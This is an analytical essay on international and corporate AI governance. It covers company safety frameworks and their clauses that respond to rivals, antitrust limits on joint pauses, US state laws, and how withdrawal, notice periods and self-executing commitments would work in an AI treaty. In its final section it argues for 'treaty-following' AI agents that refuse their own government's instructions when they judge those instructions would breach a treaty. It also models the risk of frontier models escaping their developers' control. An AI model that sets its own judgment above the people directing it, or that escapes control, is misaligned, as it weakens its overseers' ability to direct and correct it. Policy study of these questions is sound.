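The United States and China also lead AI groups of their own. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that it appeals to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving a few American companies in control. The United States never joined, so it cannot weaken the organization by leaving, but China could, because the organization presumably relies on Chinese models and money.

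The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The declaration protects AI technology and supply chains from rivals but does not require members to test models, report incidents or limit training runs.

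The United States has much less reason to leave Pax Silica than to leave a safety agreement, because the group protects the American lead and requires little restraint from American companies. This fits Heinkelmann-Wild's observation that Washington usually stays in institutions it can shape. If the United States left, Japan, South Korea and others could still coordinate their supplies of materials and memory chips. But they would lose the access to American chip designs that was part of the bargain, and probably much of their reason to restrict sales to China.

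Pax Silica could also affect which countries stand by a safety agreement after the United States leaves it. Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea belong to both Pax Silica and the network of AI institutes. They might worry about losing access to chips if they defended safety rules that Washington had rejected. Canada and Mexico worried similarly about trade when they hesitated to save the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017.

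### The American case against global rules

The administration's main reason is that it wants to keep America's lead over China. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Bessent added a safety justification, saying that American laboratories must stay ahead because this is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

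Trump also argues that existing law is enough. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department), he wrote before the September summit. He claimed that China also wanted to keep things as they were. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that AI must always remain under human control. This does not directly contradict Trump, but it hardly supports him.

The third objection is about who governs AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). He accepts talks between governments but rejects "a globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

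Kratsios's worry about drift has some basis, because a dialogue can create pressure to accept rules. The general aims of the UN climate convention led to Kyoto's binding targets within five years. But a powerful state can still refuse such rules, and the United States never had to meet the Kyoto targets.

Some of the strongest replies have come from the companies the administration wants to protect. On 23 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that "no nation can manage this alone" and proposed starting with something every government could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify one another's commitments, and finally a global alert system.

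OpenAI's Sam Altman also called for fast, shared reports of incidents. He said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. If that is right, a leading developer has more room to slow down than the argument about a race with China implies. His statement is weaker evidence that a whole country has the same room, since one company can pause while its American rivals continue.

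Global rules also have critics outside the White House. Clément Delangue, who runs the open-source AI company Hugging Face, told the Council that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. Extensive testing and verification could make that worse, because the richest companies can afford them most easily. Delangue also complained that when his company tried to defend itself against a cyberattack, the safeguards on closed American models blocked his team, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

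Pakistan's foreign minister supported human control over AI but warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Developing countries that share this concern might resist strict limits even if a future American president wanted them.

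## Commitments by AI companies when one company leaves

Governments have not agreed on limits for training frontier models, so most of the existing limits are promises made by companies. A company can drop such a promise far more easily than a state can leave a treaty, because there is usually no notice period and no other party can penalise it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, the company needs its board's approval to change the policy, but it can publish the new version on the day it takes effect. The United States, by comparison, had to wait a year to leave the Paris Agreement.

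A legislature can turn a company's abandoned promise into a legal duty, and the company then has to comply or leave that market. States are freer in this respect, because nobody can bind them to a treaty without their consent.

### The Seoul promises and the White House accord

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 at a summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China among the signatories. Meta and xAI also signed. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later. The UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025.

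Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below that level.

The commitments contain no procedure for leaving, and no signatory appears to have formally withdrawn. Several did not do what they had promised. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, listed only twelve published policies some months after the deadline, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had none that METR counted. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had published details of the safety tests. Google denied this. The British government had no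 power to penalise the company even if the accusation was right.

A newer promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also created no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed it on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

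### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and ways to exploit them, threats from people trying to misuse the models, and worrying new capabilities. xAI and the Chinese developers were not members.

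Like incident reports between governments, these warnings require little from each member and help it protect its own models. An agreement to share them is therefore more likely to survive a company's exit than a promise to hold back a model.

But the leading company would lose the least by leaving, because it would already have seen most of the dangers found in the others' models. It would also keep what it had learned from the other members.

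### Europe's code and the law behind it

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code was published in July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No major signatory appears to have left since. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices match the code and California law. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

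Meta's refusal did not release it from the Act. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act has further requirements for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must:

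- notify the European Commission;
- test the models, including by trying to make them behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the models against theft and cyberattack.

These duties began in August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. A signatory can cite the code as evidence that it complies. Meta has to show in its own way that it complies, and can expect more questions from the Commission. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright.

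Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be around $6 billion. If Google or OpenAI left the code, it would still have all its legal duties but would lose a convenient way to prove that it complies with them. None of the agreements between states examined so far has this kind of backing.

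The Act's duties depend on a company offering its model in Europe, and in 2024 Meta withheld some models from the European market because of the regulatory climate there. A developer that used its strongest model only inside the company, outside Europe, could probably avoid most of these duties.

### Clauses that respond to a rival

Companies' own safety frameworks are more detailed than the Seoul commitments about when a model is too dangerous to release. The three leading developers' frameworks also allow them to take into account a rival that proceeds without similar safeguards.

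| Company | Latest framework | How a rival's conduct matters | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, revised April 2025 | Can lower the safeguards OpenAI requires | Public announcement; OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Can make the added risk from Anthropic's models look smaller | Approval by the board and an independent trust |
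| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Can make the added risk of a release look low | None specific to this clause |

OpenAI's clause is the most direct. The company wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of the decision to make tests for disinformation voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI said this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

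Anthropic changed its policy more. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Version 3.0 (February 2026) separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

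Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, and the promise ends if it no longer believes that lead is significant. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic must then match them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has one close rival with weak safeguards, which is when a promise would hurt it most. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider pausing" in that case.

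Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026. One let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The board and the trust must also approve a risk report if comparisons with other developers play a major part in a decision to proceed.

These provisions may soon matter. On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the company's threshold for AI-accelerated research, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's overall progress.

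Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Google considers its rivals when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If similar public models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google can also judge its protection against theft adequate if it matches that of other developers of similar models.

Google DeepMind has revised the framework three times since the start of 2025. The September 2025 version began to cover the risk that models could manipulate people on a large scale, and the April 2026 version added earlier warning levels and stronger security against misuse. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described the update as an improvement but found that the framework still relied on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

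### How one defection can spread

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, have equally capable models. Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Their chance of success is 1 per cent if all three models have strong safeguards and 10 per cent if any one does not.

C drops its safeguards to release a model sooner. B starts losing customers and reasons that attackers can already get what they want from C, so dropping its own safeguards would add almost no risk. A then reasons the same way about B and C.

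On these assumptions, A and B are right about the immediate risk, but they have made C's decision much harder to reverse. If C alone restored its safeguards, attackers would switch to A or B and the danger would stay at 10 per cent. To lower it, all three would have to restore their safeguards together, and none would have a reason to go first.

The argument is even weaker for a model that escapes its developer's control. C's unsafe model does not make B's any safer, so each company that drops its safeguards adds a separate danger. Suppose each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with safeguards and a 10 per cent chance without them.

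| Companies without safeguards | Catastrophe through misuse | Catastrophe through loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% |
| C | 10% | 12% |
| C and B | 10% | 20% |
| All three | 10% | 27% |

OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk would therefore stop B from following C in the last column, but not in the middle one. Its promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival would slow the decline but not prevent it, because B could keep its safeguards just above C's and lower them again if C made further cuts.

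Google's framework partly reflects this difference. Under it, Google compares its release with other public models when the danger is misuse. For models that could automate AI research, Google makes no such comparison when deciding whether they are safe to deploy, but it does for security against theft.

### The companies' case for these clauses

Anthropic argues that the total danger depends on what every developer does, so a company that pauses alone could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. Google makes the narrower claim that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer of similar models adopts them.

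Honesty is another reason to make promises conditional. If a company would abandon a promise under pressure, it might as well explain in advance when it would do so and who would have to approve. Conditional promises can also raise standards as well as lower them. For example, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost.

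These arguments are strongest when a rival is close behind and customers can switch easily. But Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise while acknowledging that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. The clauses also leave each company to judge its rivals' safeguards, often without enough information, when it would profit from finding them weak.

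A company could also choose to bear the cost. Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) made that objection in September, and within weeks Anthropic had begun to do a little of what it suggested.

### Proposals to slow every developer

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei published an essay with three proposals: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and talks with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

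On 30 November Amodei went further and outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments, audits and access to companies' work for outside evaluators. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one, faster than people can check the results. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he fears authoritarian states would take the lead.

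Anthropic has started with its own wait of only 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the period could grow. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and delayed training its next one by at least six weeks. The difference between 14 days and 60 suggests how much more a leading developer is willing to give up when its rivals have to do the same. Anthropic remains free to shorten its own wait if they don't.

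The other leading companies support limits in general more clearly than they support this plan. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked on the same day for strict limits. OpenAI's leaders said that developers should prove their safety measures before building more capable systems, but this does not mean they accept a 60-day wait. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

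Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The objection has some force. Anthropic can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and a compulsory wait would protect whoever was ahead when it began. Investors did not seem alarmed either. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. The wait, however, would mainly affect the few companies with models good enough to help build their successors, and Congress could exempt smaller developers from the most expensive requirements.

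### Why the companies cannot simply sign a pact

The companies might avoid the chain of defections by signing a contract to keep their safeguards or wait 60 days, with a penalty for any company that left. American antitrust law makes such a contract risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. They could see a joint delay of new models as an agreement to limit output.

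A safety motive might not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition. No court has ruled on a joint pause in AI development, and a narrow technical standard might be lawful. But executives who misjudge what the law allows risk criminal prosecution, and customers and competitors can sue their companies for triple damages.

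Antitrust law also makes such a pact vulnerable when a company leaves. Courts would not enforce an illegal contract, so the remaining companies could not collect the penalty from the company that left. If they jointly refused to do business with it, they might break the law again.

AI companies have asked for an exemption, and critics on the left and right oppose it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion article, argues that the companies want permission to form a cartel. The critics' suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss when to release models could easily start discussing prices.

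The companies can still slow down individually, share research on safety and lobby together for a law. The White House accord also commits its signatories to regular meetings on safety standards, but a president's approval does not make them immune from private lawsuits. If Congress imposed the wait, the companies would not need an agreement, and none of them could opt out.

### What state laws preserve

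Three American states have turned some voluntary promises into law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that companies' own frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California and New York.

| State law | Takes effect | Companies covered by the main duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
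| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

California counts a company as a frontier developer if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Fines there can reach $1 million per violation. New York has the same maximum for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to require independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

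If a large developer renounced the Seoul commitments and deleted its safety policy, California would still require it to publish a framework, follow it, report serious incidents and protect employees who raised concerns about catastrophic risks. If the company changed its framework significantly, it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so other companies and the public would know what it had abandoned.

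But the company writes the framework, so it can lower its standard or add a clause about rivals, and then comply with California law by following the weaker text. An Illinois audit would make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but not to rewrite it. State laws do more to preserve evidence of what companies are doing than to preserve the safeguards. The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe how they handle them.

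The state laws could also disappear. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and Congress could override them with a weaker national standard. Amodei's plan would instead set a national minimum and let states go further, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the plan's chances, but Trump could still veto it.

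## Withdrawal terms and automatic commitments for an AI agreement

No government has yet negotiated exit terms for a treaty that limits AI training, but researchers have proposed some. Two of the proposals are detailed enough to compare clause by clause. Finke would let a state leave after four months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require a year's notice and would not let the departing state keep its AI chips.

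### Two proposals compared

| Term | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First members | NATO states and China | The United States and China, then as many others as possible |
| Main limit | A cap on the computing power used to train a model | No training above 10²⁴ operations, monitoring above 10²², and limits on AI research |
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited, with a review every three years |
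| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests |
| Notice | Four months | Twelve months |
| Duties during the notice period | Existing duties continue | Existing duties continue, and the state gives up its large chip clusters and helps to certify that it cannot build dangerous AI |
| After the exit | No special rules | Other members may use force to stop the state building superintelligence |

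Finke assumes that members could not switch off one another's chips, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government that wanted to leave but had no lawful way out might break the agreement. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause only if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, but that example gives only partial support because Japan's notice eventually ended the treaty for every member.

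Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believe that superintelligence built anywhere could lead to human extinction, so they want to stop every state, including former members, from building it. A departing state would spend its year of notice helping inspectors certify that it could no longer train or run dangerous systems. It would have to destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or move them abroad under control approved by the agreement's governing council. The other members could later sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duties during the notice period go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in existing treaties.

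These terms might work against a small country under pressure from both the United States and China, but they would be much harder to apply to the largest member. A government that left to build better AI would be very unlikely to hand over its chips first. If the United States were the one leaving, China would have to threaten force against a nuclear power to enforce the terms.

The largest member could also obstruct inspections while leaving. The first members of the governing council would be the United States and China, and the council would decide by consensus whether to send inspectors to a suspected site. Unless the agreement suspended a departing member's vote, the United States could block inspections of its own data centres throughout its year of notice.

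Finke's fixed term creates a different problem, because the largest member could wait for it to end. During the five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could either agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. A member could refuse the extension without giving a reason or advance notice. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the next phase if unanimity seemed unlikely. That would help only if the group could act without the largest member.

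A cap fixed for five years would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained within the cap at the end of the term could be as capable as one that would have needed 243 (3⁵) times as much computing power at the start. They would restrict research on better algorithms partly for this reason. Their council could also lower the cap, though the United States or China could veto the change.

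### What a notice period buys

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which an outside state obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. Four months is the record for building a frontier data centre, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one takes 12 months. Four months' notice would let a member leave in time to stay ahead of the outsider.

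The same figures look less reassuring when the departing state is the one building a data centre. Finke's cap applies to training, so a member could lawfully build one during its notice period, starting on the day it gives notice.

| Months after notice | Four months' notice | Twelve months' notice, with inspections throughout | Twelve months' notice, but inspections stop after four months |
|---|---|---|---|
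| 0 | Construction starts | Construction starts | Construction starts |
| 4 | The fastest data centre is ready, and training above the cap becomes legal | The data centre is ready, but the cap still applies | The data centre is ready, and illegal training can start unseen |
| 12 | The departing state has had eight months of unrestricted training | Unrestricted training can start | The departing state has had eight months of secret training |

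With four months' notice, the fastest-built data centre could be ready on the day the cap stopped applying. The largest member might not need to build one, because American companies already have large data centres serving customers and could switch some of them to training on the first day after the exit.

A twelve-month notice period would give the remaining members more time to prepare. A member that needed a year to build a data centre could have it ready when the departing state resumed training, rather than eight months later. The departing government would also have more time to change its mind. North Korea gave notice of leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and reversed the decision before the notice period ended.

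But the extra eight months help only if the limits and inspections continue throughout the notice period. If inspectors lost access after four months, the departing state could train in secret while the others kept to the cap. The others would be worse off than with four months' notice, because they would still be holding back and might not know they were in a race.

Small gaps between rivals make this more dangerous. If China and the United States progressed equally fast when unrestricted, eight months of secret training would let China make up its lag of about seven months.

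A slow response to a lawful exit could have the same effect. Suppose the leader is only two months ahead and the country in second place gives notice first. If the leader takes three months to give its own notice, its restrictions end three months after its rival's. It loses its two-month lead and falls a month behind. This happens whether the notice period is four months or twelve, since both countries must serve the same period.

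Governments that knew this might all give notice on the first day as a precaution. The drafters could reduce this pressure by letting any member that gives notice within, say, 60 days of the first member's notice leave on the same date as that member. No member would then fall behind by negotiating first. The rule would make it easier for everyone to leave together, but members could still withdraw their notices if the talks succeeded.

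### Terms that protect the members who stay

Both proposals require a state to cite extraordinary events when it leaves, but a determined government can always find some. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. Russia could not have removed that objection by complying better. A written reason is more useful when the members can fix the problem. If a state said it was leaving because an outsider had built a large data centre, the others could ask for evidence and offer to adjust the limits.

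The members would need to meet quickly after one gives notice of withdrawal. The Open Skies Treaty allows up to 60 days before its members must confer about a withdrawal, which would take up half of a four-month notice period. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a state facing a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days, so a meeting within two weeks of a withdrawal notice seems feasible. The departing state should attend to answer questions, but it should lose its vote on inspections and on the agreement's future as soon as it gives notice.

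A duty of confidentiality is a good candidate for a survival clause, because a former member would only have to keep secrets it had already promised to keep. Intelligence services commonly follow a "third-party rule", which forbids passing on shared information without permission from the service that supplied it. An AI agreement could apply that rule to former members too. Incident reporting requires more active cooperation, so it would be safer in a separate agreement, like the missile launch notices that Russia promised to continue when it suspended New START.

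Returning shared data is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues propose that their agreement's technical body pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If the United States left, it would already have the inspection results and records of Chinese sites. It could promise to delete them, but nobody could confirm that every copy was gone, and its analysts would still remember what they had read.

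Limiting what members can take home would work better. Scher and colleagues' draft already does this for tests of AI models, which the technical body's staff would carry out in monitored facilities. Governments might receive a summary but would not get access to another country's model. The same approach could protect more of the inspection data. But the United States and China would probably not trust conclusions they could not check themselves, which is why the draft gives them all the data.

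Replacing the largest member's funding is a simpler problem. If an inspectorate cost $100 million a year and the largest member paid a quarter, a reserve of $50 million would replace its share for two years. Members could build up that reserve before the limits took effect. But the largest member might fall behind on its payments, as the United States has at the UN. The others would have to be ready to fill the reserve themselves if this happened from the start.

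Entry-into-force rules can also keep one state from determining whether the whole agreement takes effect or survives. Duties to share tests and report incidents could start once a modest number of countries had ratified, whatever their computing power. Limits on training could start only after the leading AI states had ratified, because the limits would achieve much less without those states. The agreement should also state that duties already in force continue if membership later falls below either threshold.

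Easy re-entry would suit a state that left after a change of government. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement within a month of asking, and could not have done so if the other members had wanted to renegotiate its terms. But an AI agreement with unconditional re-entry would let a state leave, train a more powerful model and return with that advantage. A returning state should have to declare any models it trained while outside and submit them for testing. If the members want it back, they should not also require a unanimous vote, because a single rival could then keep it out.

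### Commitments that take effect automatically

All these terms depend on governments doing what they promised. Self-executing commitments could reduce that dependence, and three kinds could apply to AI.

| | Adjustable limits | Shared chip keys | Treaty-following agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An outsider exceeds the limit | A chip's permission expires | An instruction would breach the treaty |
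| Who judges | Inspectors or the members | The states that hold the keys | The AI agent, guided by a human tribunal |
| How a departing state could disable it | Hide its training runs | Use chips without locks, or break the locks | Retrain or replace the agents |
| Technical readiness | Usable now if members can detect the trigger | Some parts exist, but their security is unproven | Experimental |

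### Limits that follow an outsider

Most proposals for AI treaties leave changes in the limits to regular reviews. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one proposal for members to meet at least once a year in Geneva, and a separate recommendation to revise the threshold as often as every couple of months. Members can delay or block a change at such a review. An automatic clause would set the new limit in advance, as the 1936 naval treaty did for guns.

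For example, the members might agree that if an outsider trained a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, their own limit would rise to 3 × 10²⁴ after 60 days. They would have less reason to leave, because the agreement would no longer keep them as far behind the outsider. But they would also be allowed to train more dangerous models. After the largest member left, its training would determine how far the remaining members' limit rose. The clause therefore needs a fixed maximum that applies whatever outsiders do.

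The trigger would be hard to detect, because a training run is much harder to observe than the data centre that houses it. Governments could instead use the data centre's estimated capacity as the trigger, but then the limit would sometimes rise because of a facility that only ran models for customers. A departing state could also spread its training across several smaller sites.

An automatic rule could tighten limits too. To offset a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. If these cuts took effect unless members voted to stop them, the largest member could not block them by refusing to agree. The snapback in the Iran deal worked similarly. But if the largest member then left, the others would probably want to stop the cuts.

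### Chips that need several keys

A more ambitious proposal would build the limits into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an AI chip with an added security processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could verify how the chip was being used or block forbidden computations. Its design would have to be open to inspection and able to withstand attacks by governments.

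Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how several states could control the rules on such a chip:

1. Each participating state or group of states has a secret cryptographic key, which it uses to sign changes to the rules.
2. The chip accepts new rules only if all these states have signed them.
3. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, perhaps three months.
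4. A majority of the states can extend the current version if they cannot all agree on a new one.
5. If nobody supplies a new version or an extension in time, the chip locks.

Suppose the keyholders are the United States, China and a group of other countries, and the United States leaves. China and the group can extend the existing rules, so their chips continue to work, but they cannot change the rules without an American signature. Manufacturers would set up the chips during assembly to recognise each keyholder, so the United States could keep its veto after leaving. The agreement would need a way for the remaining keyholders to remove a former member as a keyholder.

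The remaining members might also want to stop American chips from working. They could refuse to extend the rules, but that would lock their own chips as well. To stop only American chips, they would need a separate operating licence for each chip, and the result would depend on how many states had to sign each licence. If one signature were enough, the United States could keep licensing its own chips. If every state had to sign, any of them could shut down another's chips at any time. Under majority rule, China and the group could act together against the United States, which gives the United States a good reason never to accept the arrangement.

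Scher and colleagues mention a blunter option, in which the United States and China would each install switches in the other's chip clusters that could permanently disable them. Either country could then respond to a withdrawal without the other's cooperation. But a stolen code or a false alarm could destroy computers that hospitals and banks relied on.

Even with locks, a state that could make its own chips could leave gradually by producing unlocked ones. Aarne and Petrie point out that this would give the others time to react, and that no country yet has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. A state could also use older chips or tamper with the new ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every thousand finished chips in detail. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one compromised chip if a state slipped 1,000 into production.

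Locked chips might make an agreement less stable if one state secretly learned to break the locks. The others would discover the violation but would need time to unlock their own chips, during which the violator could extend its lead. If the chips only reported their activity, the others could abandon the limits at once. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable. The exception would be a danger that developed so fast that a few hours of unrestricted use could be decisive, but they do not find this very plausible at present.

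They also modelled when a state would break an agreement. In their model, a perceived 10 per cent chance that a race would end in catastrophe could be enough to deter both sides. A simplified calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the existing balance of power is worth 1 to each state, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. A state that breaks the agreement first and has a 75 per cent chance of winning can expect 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 if there is no risk of catastrophe. It therefore gains by racing only if it thinks that risk is below about 11 per cent.

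The largest member may be more confident, expecting perhaps a 95 per cent chance of winning. The same calculation would then give 1.425, and only a risk of catastrophe above about 30 per cent would deter it. An agreement that looks stable between equals could therefore fail when one state is well ahead.

The hardware is also unfinished. In mid-2025, Scher and Thiergart estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that secure cryptographic functions on chips would take one to three years. Many AI chips already had such functions, but it was unclear how well they would withstand a determined attack. Tamper-evident chips, which reveal tampering but do not prevent it, would take one to five years. Negotiators in late 2026 could start funding this work, but they should not make an agreement depend on it.

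### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments increasingly use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building these agents so that they obey their government except when an instruction would violate a particular treaty. The agent would check each goal or action before proceeding:

1. It looks for parts of the treaty that might apply.
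2. It considers what those parts could mean in the circumstances.
3. If the answer is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal that the treaty has set up.
4. It estimates the chance that the action would be a breach.
5. It refuses if that chance is above the level the treaty allows.

The agent would judge first, but the tribunal's human members would make the final decision on what the treaty meant. They could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance to give agents more guidance.

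*Treaty-Following AI* leaves open how agents should treat a withdrawal. The most natural answer is that they should apply the treaty until the notice period ends. If a government asked its agents in the sixth month of a 12-month notice period to help prepare a secret training run, they would refuse. After the exit, they could stop applying the limits on training but continue to protect other members' confidential data.

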